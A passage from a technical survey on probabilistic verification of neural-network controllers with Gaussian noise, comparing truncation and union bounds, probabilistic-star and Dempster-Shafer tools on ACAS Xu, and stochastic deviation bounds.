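In the running example with k = 3, this product form gives 0.126, compared with 0.135 from the union bound. With k = 5, both give 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ and differ by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The gap is about half the square of Tδ when Tδ is small, so the product form helps noticeably only when the union bound is already weak. The product form also never exceeds 1. With k = 3 and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the union bound is 2.7 and the product form is 0.93.

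The product form can fail when the steps are dependent. If no run has more than one excursion, the probability of an excursion equals the sum of the per-step probabilities, even though each disturbance on its own is exactly Gaussian. With k = 3 and 50 steps, that sum is 0.135, while the product form gives 0.126.

This cannot happen if the disturbances at all steps are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Šidák's inequality, which the previous section applied to the components of one noise vector, also applies to the same component at different times, so the product form holds for any correlation between the steps if the truncation intervals are centred at zero. The Gaussian correlation inequality extends this to centred balls and ellipsoids.

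The product form also holds if the probability of an excursion is at most δ at every step, whatever the earlier disturbances were. The analyst can then multiply the conditional probabilities one step at a time. Wu and colleagues obtain their (1 − ε)^T from a one-step bound in the same way. If neither condition is certain, using the sum is safer.

### Adding, dropping and renormalising the tail

An analyst who truncates the noise at level 5 and finds no unsafe states can report a failure probability of at most 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. If the premises hold, this bound is sound for the system with untruncated Gaussian noise.

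The same computation also shows that the system never fails if its noise never exceeds five standard deviations. This result applies to the real system only if the real noise has such a limit. Published theorems often assume such a limit. For example, the result in *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* is for a normal disturbance truncated at γ standard deviations, where γ is a parameter of the algorithm.

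Alsmeier and colleagues likewise assume bounded noise and mention truncated Gaussians as an example. They prove that their network satisfies the constraints along the whole trajectory with probability 1. The safety argument relies on the noise bound. The noise distribution matters only for showing that the state almost surely avoids a set of zero volume where the original controller may change abruptly.

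Dropping the tail matters most for guarantees without a time limit. The running example stays in [−1, 1] forever with probability 1 when the noise is cut at level 5, but with probability 0 under the full Gaussian. Over a finite horizon, a guarantee for truncated noise is easy to convert. It holds until the first noise sample beyond the truncation level, so the failure probability under Gaussian noise is at most the sum of the tail masses over the horizon.

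Renormalising creates a different problem because it makes any calculated failure probability conditional on there being no excursion. It divides the part of the Gaussian density inside the region by that part's mass, so that the result integrates to 1. Drawing Gaussian samples and discarding those outside the region has the same effect.

Let q be this conditional failure probability, and let η be the probability of at least one excursion within the horizon. In the worst case every run with an excursion fails, so

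P(failure within the horizon) ≤ (1 − η)q + η.

The theorem is the case q = 0, with the union bound in place of η. Suppose a tool cuts the noise in a 50-step problem at level 4 and reports q = 10⁻⁶. The probability of an excursion is about 0.0032, and so is the bound for Gaussian noise, which is over 3,000 times the reported figure. Using q alone as the bound for Gaussian noise is unsound in general. In the running example with a limit of 0.6, cutting at level 3 gives q = 0, although failure is possible under Gaussian noise.

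*ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) gives both a probability and a normalised density for probabilistic stars, which are sets defined by linear constraints on Gaussian variables. The probability of a star is the probability that the Gaussian variables satisfy the constraints. The density is exp(−zᵀz/2)/l inside the constraints and zero outside, where l is a normalising constant. Dividing by l makes the density integrate to 1, however small the star's probability is. In m dimensions, that probability is l/(2π)^(m/2), so an analyst who keeps only the normalised density and discards l can no longer recover the probability.

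### A safety filter tested with truncated noise

Frauenknecht and colleagues' experiments show how these distinctions apply in practice. Their method is a safety filter for reinforcement learning. Before each action, the filter predicts the set of states that could follow over the next few steps. If that set violates a constraint, the filter searches for the smallest change to the action that avoids the violation. The predictions come from several neural networks, each of which outputs a mean and a variance for the next state.

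The networks model the noise as Gaussian, but the theorem about the predicted sets assumes the real noise is bounded. After scaling by the noise level, the squared length of the noise vector must be at most a constant ε. If this bound and the assumptions about the learned model hold, the ellipsoids contain every state the real system can reach.

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the theorem by simulating a cart balancing a pole, a system with four state variables. They set ε to the 99% quantile of the chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is 13.3, so the noise came from a Gaussian truncated to a ball with a radius of 3.64 standard deviations. They simulated 100,000 trajectories from one starting state, and all stayed inside the predicted sets.

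This is useful evidence about the learned model, because some trajectories might have left the sets if the networks had underestimated the noise or predicted the wrong average motion. The test also checks the implementation and the allowance for linearisation error. However, the simulator drew its noise only from the region that the sets allow for, so the test provides no evidence about what happens beyond that region, and more runs would not change this.

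With the full Gaussian, each step would have a 1% chance of an excursion. Over 15 steps, the horizon that Frauenknecht and colleagues use for this system elsewhere, the union bound is 0.15. About 14,000 of 100,000 runs would contain at least one excursion. Many of those runs would probably still stay inside the sets, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Lowering the union bound to 0.001 would require increasing the radius of the noise ball from 3.64 to about 4.94 standard deviations, which would enlarge the predicted sets accordingly.

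The filter used to train agents is further from a guarantee. It propagates a Gaussian covariance without the allowance for linearisation error, then truncates the predicted state distribution at a chosen probability level. The levels were 70% over 10 steps for a pendulum, 95% over 15 steps for the cart and pole, and 40% over 9 steps for a drone. Even if the Gaussian predictions were exact, the excluded probabilities would add up to 3.0, 0.75 and 5.4 respectively. The bound is vacuous for the pendulum and the drone, because it exceeds 1, and very weak for the cart and pole.

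The drone's level is so low because its ellipsoid has a radius of only 3.19 standard deviations in twelve dimensions. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that their simplifications break the formal guarantees. They report substantially fewer constraint violations than with an earlier filter based on neural networks. This is experimental evidence that the filter helps, but it does not bound the failure probability.

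### Why most excursions are harmless

The proof shows that every failing run contains an excursion, but the converse is usually false. In the running example, with the limit of 0.6 and noise cut at level 3, if a disturbance of 0.31 arrives when the state is at 0, the union bound counts the run as a failure even though the state moves only to 0.31, about half the limit. Without further noise, the state would be at 0.155 one step later. A single disturbance would have to exceed six standard deviations to push the state from 0 past the limit.

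About 12.6% of runs contain an excursion at this level, but the true failure probability is about 10⁻⁵, so only about one in 13,000 runs with an excursion fails. The bound counts every run with an excursion as a failure because the set computation stops at the edge of the truncation region and does not determine where the state goes afterward.

The argument is also pessimistic inside the region, because it treats all disturbances as equally important, however unlikely. The limit of 0.6 rules out levels above 3 only because the computed set allows for a long series of near-maximal disturbances in the same direction. Wu and colleagues make the same criticism of their method based on recorded disturbances, which gives rare tail events as much weight as common ones.

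Following excursions explicitly can show that some of them are harmless. With the original limit of 1 and the noise cut at level 4, the state stays below 0.8 before any excursion. If one disturbance then leaves the region but stays within six standard deviations, the state is still below 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 1. If there are no more excursions, the state is below 0.9 one step later and remains below the limit.

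A run can now fail only if it has two or more excursions or a disturbance beyond six standard deviations. For independent noise, the probability of excursions at both steps of a given pair is (6.3 × 10⁻⁵)². Summing over the 1,225 pairs of steps gives 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, and disturbances beyond six standard deviations add 9.9 × 10⁻⁸. The new bound is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁶, nearly six times lower than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ from the basic argument.

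Unlike the basic argument, this refinement needs independence, or at least a bound on the probability of two excursions. It also takes more computation. For a general closed loop, the tool has to repeat the set computation for each step at which the single excursion might occur, which here means 50 more analyses.

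## Measuring probability inside the truncated region

The union-bound argument gives no result when a computed set overlaps the unsafe region, even if the runs that reach the overlap are extremely rare. In the running example with a limit of 0.6, the truncation level therefore cannot exceed 3, and the best bound is about 0.13. Measuring the probability of the overlap allows a higher truncation level and a much smaller bound.

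### An interval instead of a yes or no

Let the violation mass m be the probability that the system fails without an excursion. As before, η is the probability of at least one excursion within the horizon. A run with an excursion may or may not fail, so

m ≤ P(failure within the horizon) ≤ m + η.

The upper limit equals the earlier bound, (1 − η)q + η, because m = (1 − η)q. Here q is the probability of failure given no excursion.

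If the tool computes m exactly, raising the truncation level can only tighten the interval. Some runs that used to count as excursions now stay inside the region. Any that fail now count toward m, which raises the lower limit, and any that don't fail no longer count toward the upper limit, which lowers it.

In the running example with the limit of 0.6, the true failure probability is about 10⁻⁵, and m cannot exceed it. The upper limit is therefore at most about 0.0032 at level 4, 4 × 10⁻⁵ at level 5 and 10⁻⁵ at level 6, where it almost equals the true value. To get these upper limits, the tool has to calculate m, which requires sets that have a probability attached.

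### How a probabilistic star moves through a network

A star is the set of points x = c + Vα, where the vector c and matrix V are fixed and α is any vector that satisfies the linear constraints Cα ≤ d. *NNV* (2020) describes a verification tool that uses stars because affine maps and intersections with half-spaces are easier to compute for stars than for general polyhedra. *StarV* (Tran, Choi et al., 2025) presents a tool for probabilistic stars, in which α is Gaussian and the star's mass is the probability that α satisfies the constraints.

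The input star restricts each Gaussian variable to an interval, so the star's probability mass equals that of the truncation box. A linear layer x ↦ Wx + b changes the star's center c to Wc + b and its basis matrix V to WV. It doesn't change the constraints on α, so the probability mass stays the same.

At a ReLU, the tool checks whether the neuron's input can be both positive and negative within the star. If so, it splits the star in two. One piece gets the constraint that the neuron's input is at least zero, and the neuron passes its input on unchanged. The other gets the opposite constraint, and the neuron outputs zero. The masses of the two pieces add up to the mass of the original star. After the last layer, the tool intersects every piece with the unsafe set and adds up the masses of the intersections to get m.

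The limits on the unsafe probability can be computed by hand for the two-neuron controller in the running example. Suppose its input is x = 0.1α, where α is standard normal and truncated at ±3, and the output is unsafe if the control exceeds 0.1 in absolute value. The input star has mass 0.9973. Splitting on the sign of x gives the pieces 0 ≤ α ≤ 3 and −3 ≤ α < 0, and the control is −0.05α in both. The output is unsafe where α is above 2 in the first piece and below −2 in the second. Each of these parts has mass 0.0214, so the lower limit is m = 0.0428. Adding the tail mass of 0.0027 gives an upper limit of 0.0455. The true probability equals the upper limit here because every input beyond the cut is also unsafe. It would equal the lower limit if all those inputs were safe.

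Splitting is exact for ReLU networks but expensive, since n neurons that can change sign may produce up to 2ⁿ pieces. StarV can therefore discard any intermediate piece whose mass is below a threshold. The tool no longer knows whether a discarded piece would have led to an unsafe output. For the upper limit to stay valid, it has to count the whole discarded mass as unsafe:

m_found ≤ P(failure) ≤ m_found + discarded mass + η.

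### ACAS Xu, property 2, network 1-6

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and its 45 neural networks are a standard benchmark. Each network has six hidden layers, takes five inputs (the distance and direction of another aircraft, its heading, and both speeds), and scores five possible advisories. Property 2 concerns cases where the other aircraft is far away and much slower. An input violates the property if the "clear of conflict" advisory gets the highest score, which in these networks means it is the least preferred.

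Tran and colleagues report the following results for the network labelled 1-6.

| | All pieces kept | Pieces below 10⁻⁵ discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Output pieces | 376,352 | 4,874 |
| Pieces that reach the unsafe set | 80,621 | 2,662 |
| Violation mass, lower limit | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Violation mass, upper limit | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0538 |
| Upper limit over all inputs | 0.0134 | 0.0673 |
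| Time | 1,287 s | 228 s |

The input star has mass 0.986574, which is the probability that five independent normal variables all fall within three standard deviations of their means. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) confirms this reading. It reports that in the original 2023 experiments, each input's distribution was centred on its permitted range, had a standard deviation of one third of the half-width, and was truncated at the ends of the range.

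The tail mass is therefore 0.013426, and adding the violation mass gives an upper limit of 0.013435. More than 99.9% of this limit comes from inputs that the analysis did not cover. The computation took more than 20 minutes, but the bound is almost the same as it would be if the network had no violations inside the box.

Discarding small pieces made the analysis five to six times faster but raised the upper limit fivefold. The gap between the two limits on the violation mass is 0.0538. If each discarded piece had a mass below 10⁻⁵, the tool discarded at least 5,383 of them. The threshold was too coarse for this problem because the total violation mass is below 10⁻⁵, so a single discarded piece could have more mass than all the violations in the box. In the full run, 21% of the output pieces reach the unsafe set, but they contain only about 0.001% of the probability.

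Truncating further out would reduce the tail mass to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ at level 4 and 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ at level 5. The violation mass of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ covers only inputs within three standard deviations, so these smaller tail masses cannot simply be added to it. The region between levels 3 and 4 has probability 0.0131, and the network may fail there too. From the existing run, we can conclude only that the violation mass at level 4 is between 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.0131. To find it, the tool would have to propagate the larger box, in which more neurons can change sign.

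In this benchmark, widening the cut to level 4 would also include inputs outside the range that the property covers, because the standard deviations come from that range. The analyst could instead keep the range and set the standard deviation to a quarter of its half-width. The tail mass would again be 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, but the distribution would be narrower and have a different violation mass.

All these figures are for a single decision by a network with a random input. In flight, each advisory affects the next input, and the system switches between the 45 networks. The probability of a wrong score at one moment is therefore not the probability that the closed-loop system fails over a time horizon.

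### The Monte Carlo figure that does not fit

Tran and colleagues also estimated the violation probability by drawing 10⁷ random inputs. The estimate for network 1-6 is 4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to four violations. The violation mass of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ is 23 times that estimate.

The two figures appear to refer to different distributions, but this does not explain the gap between them. For property 3 on network 1-7, the violation mass equals the input mass of 0.986574, while the Monte Carlo estimate is 1. The sampling is therefore conditional on the input lying in the box, whereas the mass of a star is a share of the full Gaussian. Converting between the two changes the result by only 1.4% and widens the gap. After conversion, the star result predicts about 92 violations in 10⁷ samples.

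Chance cannot explain the gap either. If the expected number of violations were 92, the probability of seeing four or fewer would be below 10⁻³³. Seeing four is compatible with a violation probability between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

The numerical integration is a more likely cause. The splitting is exact, but there is no general formula for the probability that a Gaussian vector satisfies many linear constraints, so the tool has to estimate the probability of each piece. Goubault and Putot point out that this part of the method is not guaranteed. An exact result should not depend on the number of processor cores, but when they reran the supposedly exact analysis of this network, they got 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ with eight cores, 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ with four and 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ with one. The 2023 publication had reported 1.87 × 10⁻⁵.

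The sum has 80,621 pieces, so an average error of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per piece would account for the whole gap. That doesn't prove such errors are the cause, and all five of the star results are well above the Monte Carlo estimate. The sampling code could also contain an error or draw inputs from a slightly different distribution.

Another StarV result suggests numerical error. For property 3 on network 1-7, the run that discards small pieces puts the violation mass between 0.984972 and 0.985307. The full run gives 0.986574, which lies outside that interval. If both calculations were accurate, the interval would contain the full run's value.

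For network 1-6, the disagreement hardly affects the upper limit of 0.0134, because the tail mass is much larger than either figure. At level 5 it would matter a great deal, because the tail mass would be 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ and the uncertainty about the violation mass could be several times as large. A sound bound would then need to add to m an upper limit on the integration error of each piece.

### Cruise control in a closed loop

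StarV can also analyse closed loops if the plant is linear and the network has piecewise linear activations. Each time step is then piecewise linear too, so the tool can keep splitting stars from one step to the next. Tran and colleagues test this on an adaptive cruise controller, which must keep a safe distance from the car in front. They report that the loop satisfies its specification with probability 0.9512 at horizons of 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps. The longest analysis took 29 seconds.

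The tool probably found no failures, although the reported probability seems to suggest that the controller fails about 5% of the time. Four independent normal variables cut at 2.5 standard deviations have a joint mass of 0.9512, so the reported probability would be the highest possible for that cut. This arithmetic is not conclusive, since three variables cut at 2.40 or five cut at 2.58 would give the same mass. But results from a competing method in the same table support this reading. That method computes how far the loop stays from violating the specification, and its results are clearly positive at every horizon, so the specification holds throughout the set of starting states.

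Under this reading, the satisfaction probability for the full Gaussian is between 0.9512 and 1, so the failure probability is at most 0.0488. These bounds are the same at every horizon because the excluded probability belongs to the starting state, which is drawn only once. If a fresh disturbance were also added at every step, it would fall outside a truncation at 2.5 standard deviations at least once in 50 steps with probability 0.46.

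Over a whole trajectory, unsafe pieces from different steps can overlap, because the same run may be unsafe at both step 10 and step 12. Adding their masses would then count some runs more than once. Tran gives the exact correction, which subtracts the mass of every pairwise overlap, adds back the triple overlaps, and so on. For n pieces this sum has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, which is over a million for 20 pieces. The largest single mass is a lower limit that is quick to compute, and the plain sum is an upper limit by the union bound. The tool could also remove the unsafe part of each star at the step where it first appears and continue with the rest. The removed parts would then not overlap, so their masses could simply be added.

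Results for another cruise-control specification show why such figures need checking. Tran calculates the probability that the gap between the cars becomes too small at some step within the horizon and stays too small for the next five steps. The probability is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ for a horizon of 10 steps, 0.019 for 20 and 0.012 for 30. But a run that meets this condition within 20 steps also meets it within 30, so the probability cannot fall as the horizon grows. Unless the runs differed in some other way, at least one of the last two results is wrong.

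The number of pieces can grow quickly when noise enters at every step. In the running example, the state can change sign at every step, and the controller's ReLUs split the star each time. Exact splitting would produce 2⁴⁹ pieces, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, by the end of the horizon. Discarding pieces with probability below 10⁻⁵ would not help, because even the most likely sequence of signs, in which the sign never changes, has a probability of only about 10⁻⁸. The tool would therefore discard every piece before step 50, and the upper limit would be 1. Merging pieces in which the network has the same formula would avoid this here, but only because this network is linear.

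### Dempster-Shafer structures

To avoid numerical integration over complicated pieces, Goubault and Putot divide each input's range into intervals and assign each interval a probability, which gives a Dempster-Shafer structure. When the inputs are independent, each combination of intervals is a small box whose weight is the product of the interval probabilities. They propagate each box through the network as a zonotope. If a ReLU's input can change sign within a box, they enclose the ReLU's output instead of splitting into cases.

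The total weight of the output zonotopes that lie entirely in the unsafe set is a lower bound on the violation probability, and the total weight of those that intersect the unsafe set is an upper bound. Both bounds are guaranteed because the weights come from one-dimensional probabilities and each zonotope contains all the outputs its box can produce.

Finer intervals give tighter limits. On a toy network with two truncated normal inputs, 10 intervals per input put the probability of one event between 0 and 0.01. With 100 intervals the range is 0 to 4 × 10⁻⁴, and with 1,000 it is 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The last calculation involved a million zonotopes and took about three seconds. Each added input multiplies the number of boxes, so this resolution would be impossible with many inputs.

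For property 2 on network 1-6, Goubault and Putot used 600,000 boxes and bounded the violation probability between 0 and 0.01999 in 46 seconds. The 2023 version of probabilistic stars, with small pieces discarded, gave a wider interval, from 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0528. Goubault and Putot's interval is still far too wide to settle the disagreement with Monte Carlo, because it contains all the competing figures. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) attribute much of this kind of pessimism to the set propagation. They develop a sampling method with error bounds, partly to assess how pessimistic the set-based results on ACAS Xu are.

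These ACAS Xu results are also for truncated inputs. Goubault and Putot cut the outer intervals at the ends of the input range, and the weights still sum to 1. They note that they could extend the result to the full Gaussian, as the probabilistic-star method does, but they do not. Adding the tail mass of 0.0134 gives an upper limit of 0.0334, which is half of StarV's limit when it discards small pieces and two and a half times its limit when it keeps them.

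In principle, the method doesn't have to truncate the noise. The software for plain interval structures can mark a distribution as unbounded and still return valid limits, and Goubault and Putot describe the extension to zonotopes as mainly a matter of implementation. But an interval that extends to infinity gives little information about the network's output unless the network is known to be safe arbitrarily far out. Otherwise the interval's weight has to count towards the upper limit, exactly as tail mass does.

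Assuming independence is more restrictive for closed loops, because the dynamics make the components of the state depend on each other even if they started independent. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, extend the interval method to dependent inputs by using a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. Each box then gets its weight from the copula instead of a product. The copula has to be known, and ReLUs complicate the calculation because they map every negative value to zero, which gives that single point positive probability.

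### Branch-and-bound verifiers

Branch-and-bound verifiers can stop before resolving every piece. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) checks only whether a network's output is safe with at least a required probability, such as 0.95. It starts with linear lower and upper bounds on the whole network, which give lower and upper limits on the safe probability. If the required probability lies between these limits, the tool splits the problem by the sign of one neuron's input and computes new linear bounds for each branch. It then sums the lower limits and the upper limits over all branches. It keeps splitting the branch with the widest gap between its limits until the required probability no longer lies between the two sums.

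If the tool split every neuron that can change sign, the lower and upper limits would coincide, and the branches would match the pieces of an exact star analysis. Usually it can stop much earlier. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method never gives a wrong answer and always finishes for ReLU networks. The proof assumes exact branch probabilities, but their experiments estimate these by Monte Carlo sampling, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴ in nearly all cases.

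The method also requires bounded inputs, so Wang and Tsiotras replace the range of an unbounded input with a set D that contains the input with probability 1 − δ. The linear bounds are valid only inside D, so the tool should count only the probability inside D in the lower limit on the probability of safety. It has to add δ to the upper limit, since inputs outside D may also be safe. Their pseudocode compares the summed limits directly with the required probability and has no term for δ.

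In their tests on toy networks, Wang and Tsiotras truncate Gaussian noise to a ball that holds 99.7% of its probability. Proving that a network is safe with probability at least 0.95 under the truncated noise guarantees only 0.95 × 0.997, or about 0.947, under the original Gaussian. To guarantee 0.95 under the Gaussian, the proof must establish about 0.953 under the truncated noise. A requirement of 0.999 would be impossible to prove with this ball, because even a network that is safe everywhere inside it would be guaranteed safe with probability only 0.997.

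In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour and use them to build regression trees, which divide the input space into regions. They then look for regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, using probability to prioritise which regions to divide further. This gives a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour. If the regions cover only a bounded part of the input space, the range must also account for the probability of the remainder, where safety is undecided.

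The choice between splitting inputs and splitting neurons depends largely on the number of inputs. Wang and Tsiotras compared two versions of their tool with an earlier one that splits the input space, allowing two minutes per problem. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, the earlier tool solved 92% of the problems and the better version of their tool solved 48%. On a language benchmark with 30 inputs, the earlier tool solved 42% and both versions of their tool solved about 99%. A closed loop with fresh noise at every step has one random input for each noise component and time step. Even the running example has 50 inputs, which favours splitting neurons, although the network then appears 50 times in the computation and adds neurons to split at every step.

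## Cutting every disturbance, or bounding the total deviation

After truncation, a set-based tool has to allow for every disturbance having its largest permitted size and pushing the state in the most harmful direction. Independent disturbances almost never do this, because pushes in opposite directions mostly cancel. Ignoring this cancellation is the main source of looseness in truncated bounds, and the looseness grows with the horizon. The alternative is to bound the disturbances' combined effect on the state without truncating each one.

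### A random walk of 100 steps

The effect is easiest to see without feedback. Let x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), where x(0) = 0 and the disturbances w(t) are independent standard normal variables. Suppose the horizon is 100 steps and the risk budget (the total failure probability allowed) is 0.001. Dividing the budget equally among the steps gives each a tail mass of 10⁻⁵, so each disturbance is truncated to [−4.417, 4.417]. After 100 steps the computed set is [−442, 442].

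The final state is a sum of 100 independent normal variables whose variances add up to 100, so it has standard deviation 10 and lies within 33 of zero with probability 0.999. The edge of the truncated set is 44 of these standard deviations from zero, and the probability of ending beyond it is below 10⁻⁴²⁵.

The truncated bound holds at every step, though, while the figure of 33 is for the last step only. At least half of the runs that cross a limit r at some step also end beyond r, because the remaining disturbances are symmetric. The probability of ever leaving [−r, r] is therefore at most twice the probability of ending outside it, and r = 35 is enough to contain the whole path with probability 0.999. Truncation gives an interval almost 13 times as wide.

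Feedback narrows the gap but doesn't eliminate it. In the running example, each step halves the effect of earlier disturbances, so the worst-case deviation is twice the largest disturbance. The variance of the state approaches 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or 4/3, times the noise variance, so its standard deviation settles at 0.1155. The limit of 1 is 8.66 of these standard deviations from zero. The state exceeds it with probability at most 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ at any one step, which gives a failure probability of at most 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ over 50 steps. Truncation gives a bound of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, more than 100 billion times higher. For the limit of 0.6, the same calculation gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 0.135 from truncation.

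In a one-dimensional loop that multiplies the state by L at each step, with L between 0 and 1, the long-run worst-case deviation is 1/(1 − L) times the largest disturbance, and the long-run standard deviation is 1/√(1 − L²) times that of the noise. The ratio of these factors is √((1 + L)/(1 − L)), which is 1.7 for L = 0.5, 4.4 for L = 0.9 and 14 for L = 0.99. Even a factor of 1.7 greatly reduces the tail probability, because a Gaussian tail falls roughly as exp(−k²/2) at k standard deviations. Going from 5 to 8.66 standard deviations triples k²/2, from 12.5 to 37.5.

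### Linear systems: one cut at the end

The calculation above generalises easily to linear systems. If x(t+1) = Ax(t) + w(t) and the noise has covariance Σ_w, the state covariance follows the exact recursion Σ(t+1) = AΣ(t)Aᵀ + Σ_w. The state stays Gaussian, so the analyst can propagate the covariance to the step of interest and truncate the state once at that step, instead of truncating every disturbance.

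Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2009) do this in continuous time in *Safety Assessment for Stochastic Linear Systems using Enclosing Hulls*. The noise in their model is white and Gaussian, but its mean may vary unpredictably within a bounded set. Because the system is linear, they can treat the noise and the unknown mean separately, obtaining a covariance matrix from the first and a zonotope from the second. They combine these into an enclosing hull, a function that is at least as large at every point as any probability density the state could have there.

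Integrating the hull over the unsafe set bounds the probability of being unsafe. Althoff and colleagues integrate only within γ standard deviations and count everything further out as unsafe, which adds 1 − erf(γ/√2)²ⁿ to the bound in n dimensions. The exponent is 2n because they truncate two Gaussians, one from the initial state and one from the input. With γ = 5, this adds 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ in 100 dimensions. With randomly generated system matrices, computing 500 time intervals took 0.7 seconds in five dimensions and 29 seconds in 100. Each bound is for one time interval, so a guarantee for the whole trajectory still needs a union bound.

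### What a ReLU changes

The covariance method fails for a ReLU network because the network's output is not Gaussian. If z is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, ReLU(z) is exactly zero half the time and has mean 0.40σ. The mean therefore differs from the noise-free value, ReLU(0) = 0, and the covariance no longer determines the tails. Over many steps, the distribution becomes a mixture with one piece for each pattern of active neurons. The method works in the running example only because the network there is linear.

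*Probabilistic Reachable Set Estimation for Saturated Systems with Unbounded Additive Disturbances* (2025) treats linear controllers whose outputs saturate, or stop at a maximum value. It bounds the nonlinear loop by a family of linear ones, one for each set of inputs that might be unsaturated, and constructs ellipsoids that are valid for the whole family. With m inputs, the family has 2ᵐ members. This is manageable for a vehicle with three or four inputs, but applying the same idea to hundreds of hidden neurons would be intractable.

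Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas truncate the network's random input once, to a confidence ellipsoid, and enclose the network's output over that ellipsoid, so they don't need to compute the output distribution. They describe each ReLU with input x and output y by the conditions y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy, and add inequalities that link pairs of neurons. A semidefinite program then searches for a weighted combination of these conditions that proves the output lies in some ellipsoid, and makes that ellipsoid as small as it can.

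Their method covers a single pass through a network, and Hu and colleagues extend semidefinite programming to closed loops with bounded uncertainty. To truncate only once in a noisy closed loop, one could stack the disturbances from all steps into one long vector and truncate it to a ball. For the random walk, the vector has 100 components and the 99.9% ball has radius 12.2. The largest sum of components over this ball is 122, much tighter than the bound of 442 from truncating each disturbance separately, because the ball excludes sequences in which every disturbance is extreme.

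For the running example, however, the joint ball is worse than separate cuts. The largest ball for which the limit of 1 can be proved has a radius of 8.66 standard deviations in 50 dimensions, and the noise vector falls outside it with probability 0.013. The ball is worse because it has to hold all 50 disturbances, although only the last few have much effect on the current state.

### Bounding the stochastic deviation

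Liu and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on probabilistic reachability, keep the cancellation without needing a Gaussian state. Write F(x) = f(x, π(x)) for one noise-free step of the closed loop, and assume that F has Lipschitz constant L:

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

Let x̄(t) be the noise-free trajectory with the same starting state as x(t). Suppose that, for every starting state, the stochastic deviation ‖x(t) − x̄(t)‖ is at most r with probability at least 1 − δ. The analyst can then compute the reachable set of the noise-free loop with an ordinary tool and enlarge it by a ball of radius r. The enlarged set contains the noisy state at step t with probability at least 1 − δ. Liu and colleagues call this a separation strategy, because the set computation accounts for the initial states and any bounded inputs, while the ball accounts for the noise.

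It remains to find r. Let v(t) = x(t) − x̄(t). Then

v(t+1) = F(x(t)) − F(x̄(t)) + w(t),

and the difference of the two F terms has length at most L‖v(t)‖. A natural first attempt is to follow the mean square of v. If the noise is independent between steps and sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ², the mean square is at most nΨ(t), where

Ψ(t) = σ²(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾).

This sum adds squares, so it accounts for disturbances partly cancelling each other. But a mean square limits the tails only through Markov's inequality, which gives r = √(nΨ(t)/δ). For the random walk, r is 316, which is hardly better than the bound from truncation.

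An exponential function of v controls the tails much better. The usual choice, the moment generating function, is the expected value of exp(λ⟨ℓ, v⟩) for a fixed direction ℓ. It doesn't work here because the Lipschitz condition limits only the length of F(x) − F(x̄). The loop may turn a deviation at right angles to ℓ into one along ℓ, and then the exponential grows although the deviation hasn't. Liu and colleagues therefore average over all unit vectors ℓ:

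Φ(v) = average over ℓ of exp(λ⟨ℓ, v⟩).

The averaged moment generating function is the expected value of Φ. The same average gave the sharper norm bound for a single noise vector. Φ(v) depends only on the length of v and increases with it. Adding independent sub-Gaussian noise to v multiplies the expected value of Φ by at most exp(λ²σ²/2).

Take L = 1 first. The noise-free part of a step cannot lengthen v, so it cannot increase Φ, and the noise multiplies its expected value by at most exp(λ²σ²/2). Since Φ(0) = 1, after t steps the expected value is at most exp(λ²σ²t/2). This is exactly the bound that a single sub-Gaussian vector with variance proxy σ²t would satisfy, so the norm inequality for such vectors applies to v(t). For other values of L, dividing the deviation at step t by Lᵗ gives a system with Lipschitz constant 1 and rescaled noise. The result is that, with probability at least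 1 − δ,

‖x(t) − x̄(t)‖ ≤ √(Ψ(t)·(C₁n + C₂ ln(1/δ))),

with the same constants C₁ and C₂ as for a single noise vector.

One dimension has only two directions, so Φ(v) = cosh(λv) and the constants become 2 ln 2 and 2. The probability that the deviation exceeds r is then at most 2exp(−r²/(2Ψ(t))). For the random walk, this gives a radius of 39 at step 100, compared with the exact 33. The bound is wider, but it covers every sub-Gaussian noise with the same variance proxy and every nonlinear loop with L = 1. Liu and colleagues show that the dependence on n and δ cannot be improved without further assumptions, because linear systems attain it.

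For comparison, the truncation baseline in their paper gives the radius

σ(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)·√(C₁n + C₂ ln(t/δ)).

Truncation adds up the powers of L, whereas the deviation bound takes the square root of the sum of their squares. When L = 1, the truncated radius grows as t√ln(t/δ) and the deviation bound as √t·√ln(1/δ). In one dimension, at step 100 with δ = 0.001, they are 494 and 39. This comparison slightly favors the deviation bound, because the truncated radius covers the whole path, not just step 100.

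### Whole trajectories and the eroded safe set

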